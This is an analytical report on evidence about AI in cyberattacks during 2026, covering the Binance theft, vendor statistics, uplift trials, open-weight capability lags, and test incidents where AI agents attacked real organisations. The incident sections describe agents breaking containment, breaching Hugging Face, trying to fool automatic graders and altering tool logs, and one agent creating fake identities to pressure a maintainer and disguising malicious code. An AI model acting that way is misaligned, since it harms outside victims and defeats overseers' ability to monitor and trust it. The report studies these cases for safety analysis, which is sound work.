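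Binance's account mentions AI in two roles, but does not show that a model helped the attackers plan or write anything. In June, the engineer wanted to install the coding tool. In October, the attackers reached other machines through the internal AI tool. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", which does not explain how the tool worked. It might have acted as an agent for the attackers, finding its own way to the engineers' devices, or it might have had too much access, like any other badly secured administrative program. The evidence is Binance's own forensic finding, and the company says outside experts will study the incident.

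The evidence that the attackers had AI of their own is weaker. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking unit, though North Korea denies involvement. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, said the group's novel techniques suggest that it makes ample use of AI (The Straits Times, *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*). Carlsen's inference may be right, but an elite group with years of practice can also invent techniques without AI.

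TRM Labs identified the thieves partly by similarities to earlier North Korean thefts. Geo News' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) lists three, including long preparation and transaction signatures that the thieves collected in advance and used all at once. Having the signatures ready also explains how the money could disappear in about 20 minutes. A conventional script could have used them that quickly, so the speed of the theft isn't evidence of AI.

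The group could probably have carried out a theft like this without AI. The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say* notes that US agencies warned in 2022 that TraderTraitor was using malicious software against staff at cryptocurrency companies. The group also took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. But Binance's internal AI tool may still have made a difference to this theft. If the attackers had no other way to reach those two devices that day, removing the tool would have stopped them, even though AI hadn't made them more skilled.

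### Counts of AI-enabled attackers

Security companies also publish totals that cover many attacks. CrowdStrike reported 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's article opens by saying that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled, but the total may include attacks that didn't use AI if CrowdStrike counts every attack by a group it labels AI-enabled. The article doesn't explain how CrowdStrike chose the groups.

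The following invented figures show how much this matters. There are 50 groups, and each carries out 20 attacks a year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups labelled AI-enabled | 9 | 17 | +89% |
| Attacks by those groups | 180 | 340 | +89% |
| Attacks by all 50 groups | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |

Eight more groups might have received the label because they started to use AI, perhaps only to translate phishing messages. Or analysts might have noticed only in 2025 that these groups were already using it. Victims would not have suffered more attacks in either case. The 89% could also arise if the original nine groups used AI to attack nearly twice as often, which would be a real increase.

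To tell these explanations apart, CrowdStrike could publish the number of groups with the label each year, the total number of attacks, and the trend for groups that had the label in both years. If attacks by those groups rose much faster than attacks by similar groups without AI, that would strengthen the case that AI had a real effect. But groups that adopt AI early may also be the most ambitious, so even this comparison could overstate AI's effect.

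CrowdStrike's figure is credible evidence that the number of attackers known to use AI grew in 2025. It isn't evidence that harm rose by 89%, and it can't support a claim about Claude Mythos Preview or any other model from 2026.

Check Point, another security company, said in July 2026 that over the previous twelve months, AI had gone from helping attackers prepare to carrying out parts of intrusions itself. Help Net Security quotes the company's finding that AI had generated "thousands of commands across dozens of sessions" with little human direction.

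That description closely matches the Mexican breach, which involved 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. The Straits Times' account of Check Point's report gives the Mexican breach and GTG-1002 as examples. Listing Gambit's research, Anthropic's disclosure and Check Point's report as three pieces of evidence would mean counting at least one case twice.

Check Point draws on data from more than 100,000 customer organisations and analyses about 200 million blocked attacks a day. These figures describe how much attack activity the company sees overall, so we can't tell from them how many of the attacks AI operated. To show that AI-operated intrusions have become common, Check Point would need to report how many it found out of how many intrusions it examined, using the same method in each period.

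### Old techniques on a larger scale

Britain's NCSC found in its annual review for the year to August 2026 that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack (techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*). This is consistent with its incident data, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: an exposed application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote access service (ITPro).

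The NCSC can judge only the attacks it knows about, and it may not learn that an attacker used AI. But it sees many serious British cases and would probably notice a completely new kind of attack, so the finding is good evidence that AI had not given attackers entirely new methods.

AI can cause a step change in the scale, cost or speed of attacks without introducing a new technique. Suppose an attack on a small company brings in $300 on average and an attack on a large one $20,000. If each attempt costs $1,000 in skilled labour, only large companies are worth attacking. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $100 using the same technique, small companies become profitable targets too. With 200 large companies and 10,000 small ones, the number worth attacking rises 51-fold, from 200 to 10,200.

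The NCSC later described something similar in guidance it published on 24 November, in response to a surge in malicious use of ARTEX and similar frameworks. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that the agency had recorded several incidents involving such tools since September, some of which led to intrusions or disrupted services. The attackers were exploiting weak or leaked passwords and careless settings, rather than new flaws or known ones that owners had failed to patch. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the change was in how fast and persistently attackers could work at low cost.

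Defenders might need new kinds of protection against a new class of attack, while a large increase in familiar kinds of attack makes existing protections more urgent. Such an increase can also hurt organisations that used to be safe only because nobody had time to attack them.

### Measuring uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to two groups, one with AI and one without, and give both the same task. If 48% of the people with AI finish an attack and 30% of the others do, the uplift is 18 percentage points. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word suggests an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

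Such trials also have to sort people by skill beforehand, since AI may help novices and experts differently. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta tested its Llama 3 405B model with 31 offensive security experts and 31 people who had technical skills but no offensive security experience. Meta had scheduled 85 volunteers, so 23 did not complete the study. Dropouts can distort a comparison if people give up more often when working without AI.

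*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a larger randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. The researchers gave hacking challenges to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading AI models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges included three attack chains that participants had to complete from start to finish.

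The differences between the groups in completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for more technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the first questions in each chain, so AI may have helped them more with getting started than with the later steps.

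The trial may have been too small to detect a real effect. Suppose 40 novices with AI and 40 without it attempted the easiest chain, and 48% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 30% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −3 to +39 points, which includes both no effect and a very large one. A trial with these success rates would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point difference.

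Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this result was not significant either. It is also harder to interpret, because the finishers in the two groups are not comparable if AI enables weaker participants to finish. Safeguards also affected the trial. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups, so an attacker with an unrestricted model might gain more from AI than these participants did.

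The results soon became outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, people had failed the harder challenges even with eight hours and a chatbot.

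Unlike the earlier uplift trial, this follow-up had no human control group. But the earlier participants provide a rough baseline, and the difference on the harder challenges is too large for chance to explain. That difference strongly suggests that a novice who can install Claude Code could now complete attacks that were previously out of reach, at least against systems that nobody is defending. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from better models and how much from replacing a chatbot with an agent, because both changed at once.

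Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This makes some of the times and costs lower than they would be on an untouched system. In a real investigation, it could also lead analysts to credit one model with another's work.

When an attacker's account is banned, investigators could compare how many systems the attacker broke into in the weeks before and after losing access to the model. This is a rough substitute for a controlled experiment, which can't be run on real criminals. A sharp fall would suggest that the model had helped, unless the attacker had stopped for another reason, such as fear of arrest. Little change might mean that the model had contributed little, or that the attacker had quickly switched to another one. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat analysts build a shared database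 linking AI misuse to malicious activity, which would make such comparisons possible across many attackers.

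## Assessing incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation

People directed the attacks on the Mexican agencies and Binance, however much AI they used. In 2026, AI agents also attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack, most notably while developers and evaluators were testing the agents' hacking ability. These incidents may be isolated faults that would stop once testers fixed a few set-ups, or they may be a new class of risk, in which case capable agents will do similar things in other settings.

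### The best-documented cases

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have published detailed accounts of their own incidents. OpenAI's technical report covers its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes attacks on three unnamed organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a test in which agents targeted real people on the open internet.

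| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly an internal research model; some GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Mostly Claude Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol in one run |
| Setting | OpenAI's test of exploit development | Hacking exercises run with Irregular | Two cyber ranges |
| Internet access | Supposed to be blocked | Supposed to be blocked, but open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
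| Safeguards | Cyber classifiers off | Classifiers and usual monitoring off | Cyber classifiers off |
| Outside harm | Agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories | Agents reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, ran malicious code on 15 systems and broke into another company's application | None known |
| Who confirmed it | Hugging Face and OpenAI; outside researchers checked the agents' behaviour | Anthropic, working with Irregular | AISI; GitHub confirmed that some actions broke its rules |

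A longer list would include Meta and Google models in tests run with Irregular, and an incident involving Australia's Medicare portal.

*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) treats such cases as one kind of behaviour, "genie behavior". In each case, an agent pursuing a task that someone had set went beyond what that person intended. The cases differ, though, in whether the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the targets were real.

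In Anthropic's most serious case, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In all four, its reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5's reasoning noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. The internal research model stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real. A more accurate description of the test might have prevented the Mythos 5 incident, but it would probably have helped less with Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying the company as real.

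Anthropic points out that only the newest of the three models stopped, but rightly says more testing is needed before anyone concludes that newer models behave better. The models were doing different exercises, and two of them appear in only one affected run each.

### The scale and apparent motive of the Hugging Face attack

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

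For estimating how often such incidents happen, those 700 agents are closer to one piece of evidence than to 700 independent ones. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in after one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files. If that agent had failed, most of the others might never have attacked the company. The number of agents matters more for estimating severity, because Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent could not have managed alone.

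Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) gave much the same explanation in July, based partly on Hugging Face's account. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents already had a way to generate the right answers. Their reasoning assumed that the scorer would reject answers obtained that way, but OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so these agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

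The researchers' explanation is more convincing, because a search for answers doesn't explain why agents kept going when they already had the answers. The difference matters in practice because keeping solutions off the internet would remove a reason to steal them, but wouldn't stop an agent from trying to deceive whatever grades its work.

The reports also differ on whether agents managed to alter the records of what they had done. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the changes were small tests and easy to spot, though the researchers couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. The two findings may refer to different records. Both reports say the agents were mainly trying to fool automatic graders rather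 than people.

The outside investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the period, supplied the data, and could remove confidential information from the published text. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched those in an earlier post by the researchers. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material, and they found errors in its work. Hugging Face's own investigation is better independent evidence that the break-in happened, because the company detected it before OpenAI knew of any connection.

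### Was it an outlier?

OpenAI's own report gives reasons to doubt that the behaviour behind the attack was rare, although the company calls the attack "an outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and in June they took control of an internal OpenAI system. Attempts to cheat and to probe the surrounding computers also became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model.

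Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. The behaviour that led to the break-in had been developing for two months, although the break-in itself may well have needed an unusual combination of events.

According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation should find out whether unauthorised behaviour emerged suddenly and whether it can be traced to particular training runs. OpenAI's data partly answer these questions, but only for one training run of one model. During that run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the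 question.

### Why the list misleads as a time series

In order of occurrence, the events look like this:

| Events in 2026 | When they happened | When they became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| Earlier unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents | May and June | August |
| Australia's Medicare portal | June | September |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 16 July (the break-in) and 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
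| AISI's test | 25–28 July | Early August |

Five incidents were disclosed in about two months, starting in mid-July, but at least one had occurred in every month from April to July. Counting them by disclosure date makes them look like a sudden outbreak, although much of the activity happened before the first disclosure.

One disclosure also led to others. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two victims it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Without OpenAI's announcement, these events might never have been recorded as incidents. By contrast, a security alert exposed AISI's case while the test was running. But AISI then began auditing its past evaluations, which could add older cases to the list.

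A search of old logs can produce a cluster of disclosures without any rise in the number of incidents. Uneven searches also make years hard to compare. If nobody has searched the logs from 2025 as carefully as those from 2026, a lack of known incidents in 2025 is weak evidence that there were none.

Incident databases can further distort the order of events. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the Anthropic cases under 1 September (OECD, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, 2026) and the Hugging Face attack under 21 July (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). A chart based on those dates would show the Anthropic break-ins, which began in April, as happening six weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face.

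### The missing count of agent runs

Even when incidents are dated correctly, their number can rise just because developers run more agents. Developers mostly don't publish how many runs they carry out, so outsiders can't calculate how many incidents occur per run.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had affected real organisations. This rate is useful, but to show a trend, Anthropic would also have to report how many of the runs came from each month and each model.

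Suppose half of the runs had used models from before 2026, under the same conditions, and all six affected runs had used newer models. If the six were independent, they would all fall in the same half by chance only about 3% of the time. But four of them were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company. If those four count as one incident, there are only three incidents, and the chance that all three fall in the same half is 25%, which is no real evidence of a difference between old and new models.

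Runs are also an imperfect unit because they may last ten minutes or several days. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. If developers give newer agents longer to work, the rate per run could rise while the rate per hour stays the same. The best denominator would combine the number of runs with their length, and would count runs with internet access or impossible tasks separately.

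### Shared causes

All three of Anthropic's incidents involved exercises run with Irregular, as did the Meta and Google cases. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which Irregular says it fixed before the first public disclosure. (Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, so the two companies may mean different things by "scenario".) News reports that name several developers may therefore reflect a problem at one contractor. Irregular also waited to publish until its customers had commented, so the timing of the reports depended partly on courtesy between companies.

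Survey researchers use a simple formula to estimate how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here, n is the number of observations, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike the members of a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different clusters) to 1 (identical). Suppose there are 12 incidents, four at each of three contractors, and ρ is 0.8. Together they provide about as much information as 3.5 independent incidents. This is the same problem as overdispersion in attack counts, but it is more severe here because there are so few incidents.

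The incidents have shared causes besides contractors. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved both at Hugging Face and in AISI's test, and Mythos 5 both in AISI's test and in one of Anthropic's incidents. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving AISI and Irregular as separate from the one at Hugging Face. Even if the chains of events were separate, they may have a common cause, such as how a developer trained the model. The testers had also switched off the classifiers in all three detailed cases.

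The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argued that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. That was a fair reading in July. The later cases show that the problem isn't confined to one developer's models, but they have shared causes, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

If many companies use the same model or contractor, one fault can affect all of them at once. A small number of independent incidents could therefore still cause a lot of harm.

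### AISI's test, which has a denominator

AISI's test is more informative about frequency, because AISI reported both the total number of runs and the number that included unsanctioned actions. It gave seven models a hacking challenge on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of those runs, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human reviewer refused to approve the code, so it was never added to the project.

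Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mythos 5 was responsible for the rest. That gives the following rates, with intervals that treat the runs as independent:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
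| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The overall rate of 8% depends heavily on the mix of models. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, about 26 would have been affected at the rate observed for that model.

The p-value of about 0.02 (Fisher's exact test) for the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overstates the evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for using the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that most of the 19 actions arose from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty, by an amount nobody can calculate without knowing which runs influenced which.

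The 8% also applies only to special conditions, in which AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers, and the task was hard. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents in other runs broke the limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Still, because the conditions were special, multiplying 8% by the number of agents that companies use every day would be a mistake.

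AISI's rate of one run in 12 and Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500 measure different things. AISI counted attempts, while Anthropic counted runs that got into a real organisation's systems. AISI described its agents' attempts as unsuccessful, so its rate by Anthropic's standard would probably be zero. Anthropic's total also includes runs from a large number of evaluations, and it doesn't say how many of those runs had internet access, whereas all of AISI's did.

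### Containment failures or new abilities?

The software developer Willison (2026) found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and their filters were off. Anthropic similarly considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. Its models gained access with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The set-up also made a large difference in OpenAI's follow-up experiments. The tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level when OpenAI used the software and instructions from its commercial coding product, although that result is preliminary.

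On the other hand, AISI says that open internet access and disabled classifiers had been common in frontier evaluations. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it had never before seen agents try to manipulate real people in this way. If the behaviour changed while the conditions stayed the same, the models are a more likely explanation than the conditions. However, AISI had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour during a run, so it could have missed earlier cases.

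The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that the models' abilities mattered. The agents found previously unknown flaws, shared what they learned and worked their way through a company's production systems over several days. Models from 2025 often lost track of much shorter attacks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) as of security.

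The two explanations are compatible. Better containment would probably have prevented all three documented cases. Using models from a year earlier would very likely have prevented the Hugging Face attack and possibly the most elaborate of AISI's cases, but perhaps not Anthropic's, where the techniques were simple. So the Hugging Face attack supports the claim that there is a new class of risk, while Anthropic's cases are better evidence of a badly configured test. Neither shows how often agents would act without authorisation in ordinary use.

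### What a repeat would reveal

Rerunning AISI's challenge with older and newer models under identical conditions would separate the explanations. For safety, the agents should get a simulated internet, with staff playing the people they try to contact. Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment, so that no agent can find what another left behind.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
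|---|---|
| Older models break the limits about as often as Mythos 5 | The set-up is mainly responsible, and earlier cases probably went unnoticed |
| Older models rarely do it, and newer ones do it at least as often as Mythos 5 | The risk grows as models become more capable |
| Only Mythos 5 does it often | Something about that model's training is responsible |

Evaluators would need about 75 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 5%. They should record attempts and successes separately, because an older model might try just as often as a newer one but fail. They should also include a task that no model can solve. A newer model might finish the original challenge quickly and have no reason to look outside it, so it would seem safer than it is when a task is too hard for it.

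## Checking whether attacks rose when the new capability became available

A developer's own agents can attack someone as soon as a model exists, but criminals need access to it first. If a new model caused a rise in criminal attacks, the rise should start after criminals gained access to that model or a similar one. The new model can't have caused a rise that began before then, although matching dates don't prove that AI was responsible.

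### The delays between a new model and a recorded attack

| Delay | What happens in the meantime | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Only chosen partners have the model | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners on 7 April |
| General release with safeguards | Anyone can pay for access, but the developer can block requests and ban accounts | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April |
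| Comparable open-weight model | Anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards | The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August |
| Adoption | Attackers find or build a scaffold, test it and choose targets | Attackers were using ARTEX by August |
| Detection and reporting | Victims notice the attack, investigate it and tell someone | Often takes weeks |

These delays can overlap. A criminal group can build its scaffold around a weaker model and switch to a better one on the day it comes out. Attackers don't have to wait for open weights either. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the spies behind GTG-1002 built their system around a commercial coding agent in 2025.

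A timeline of access should record periods when a model was unavailable as well as releases. When the US government restricted two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, the company disabled both for all its customers. According to Riegler and colleagues, the government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards.

Suppose a capable open-weight model comes out on 28 August, attackers need four to eight weeks to put it to use, and victims need another two to four weeks to notice and report the attacks. The first reports would arrive between 9 October and 20 November. Under these assumptions, a rise in reports in September would be too early for that model to have caused it.

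### How far open-weight models trailed

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the best public estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI gave two open-weight models 70 of its narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For each, it found the closed model with about the same success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. It made a similar comparison on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack.

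| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months leaves out the last row, so the true range is wider. The narrow-task results are better supported, because AISI found the same matches with 50 million tokens per attempt and a larger set of tasks, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in its own assessment. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

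The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers who pay for their own model use might prefer a model that cheap even if its capabilities are a few months behind.

The closed models in these comparisons all came out before the April 2026 jump, and AISI warns that the results don't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber ability. If open models followed that trend 4 to 7 months behind, they would reach Mythos Preview's level 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. They would need a jump of their own to get there by autumn 2026.

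### Kimi K3 in July

No such jump had happened by July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release as an open-weight model by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July and updated them in August.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

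The US models' ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder. ExploitBench gives partial credit, and Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing any exploits. It never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20. With no successes in 41 tries, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%, still far below the leaders' rate.

On the simulated network, the gap was smaller. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. An attacker who only wanted to take over small, badly defended networks could therefore have used an open-weight model from the end of July, if they accepted a low success rate.

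The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers still face. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so the gap in what an attacker could use was smaller than the gap in the scores.

### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said in August it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The weights would therefore be released on about 28 August, 4.7 months after Mythos Preview reached its first partners.

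Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, compared the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside the company's control. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates would run from about 6 percentage points in Mythos Preview's favour to 3 in GLM-5.3's, so chance could easily explain the difference.

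The near-tie in successful attempts doesn't show how many different flaws each model can exploit. Mythos Preview did much better in another ExploitBench test, with occasional human hints, where it ran its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws, according to The Decoder. The two results may be consistent, since its 56 successful attempts could cover 21 flaws if it exploited each of them two or three times in ten. GLM-5.3's 50 successes could come from a much smaller set of flaws that it exploits nearly every time.

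On Anthropic's internal benchmark for exploit development, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero (*Tom's Hardware's Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview succeeded on too few tasks to rank one above the other, but the results suggest that GLM-5.3 was well ahead of other open models.

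Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but some other evidence supports it. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3, released in August, was about four months behind the leading US systems. That puts it at roughly the level of April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox.

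GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to. If it memorized published exploits, its scores on known flaws may overstate its skill. But memory is a poor explanation for its success with previously unknown flaws. In one session with Anthropic's researchers, it found several in a browser and combined them into a working exploit.

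So GLM-5.3 probably came close to Mythos Preview in exploit development, though no equally detailed independent test has confirmed it. There is less reason to think it matched Mythos Preview in completing long attacks.

Later tests show that there is no single date when attackers gained Mythos-level capability, because how well models compare depends on the task. The security company A Security hid flaws in web applications, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had scored zero on Anthropic's exploit tests, found 93% of them, more than any closed model in the comparison (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). In a November test of attacks on simulated company networks, a DeepSeek model reached 73% of its goals and a restricted OpenAI model reached 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.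 The DeepSeek attempts cost two or three dollars each, and the OpenAI attempts cost $17 to $46.

### Working the prediction through

Mythos Preview reached its first partners on 7 April. Using only AISI's July estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag, someone could have forecast comparable open access between 7 August and 7 November. A rise in attacks in October falls inside that window.

A surge in attacks within the three-month window is only weak evidence that AI caused it, because the window is so wide. Suppose a surge was going to happen at some point in the year, and a surge unrelated to AI was equally likely to start in any month. The unrelated surge would start in the window a quarter of the time. Even if a surge caused by AI were certain to start in the window, a surge there would be only four times as likely under the AI explanation, which would move someone from even odds to 80%.

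The forecast also leaves out the time that adoption and reporting take. Allowing one to three months for them widens the window to five months, from 7 September to 7 February, and lowers the factor from four to 2.4. A factor of 2.4 raises a 50% probability only to about 71%. The factor is even smaller if attacks usually increase in autumn, as they did for Marsh's British clients.

We can use the release date of GLM-5.3 instead of a window. An October rise would have begun five to nine weeks after the model's weights came out, which is a plausible delay for attackers who already had a scaffold. But attackers were also using ARTEX, a free scaffold, by August. The scaffold and the capable open model arrived within weeks of each other, so we can't tell from the timing which of them contributed to a rise, or whether either did.

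GPT-5.5 makes the timing harder to interpret, because it had been on sale since April and was about as good as the early version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. If attackers needed that level of skill and could get past the safeguards, attacks should have started to rise in early summer. The argument is weaker for exploit development, because GPT-5.5 ran its own code on only two of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. A rise that did not begin until October would therefore make most sense if attackers depended on new exploits, and would be surprising if most of them were getting in with stolen passwords.

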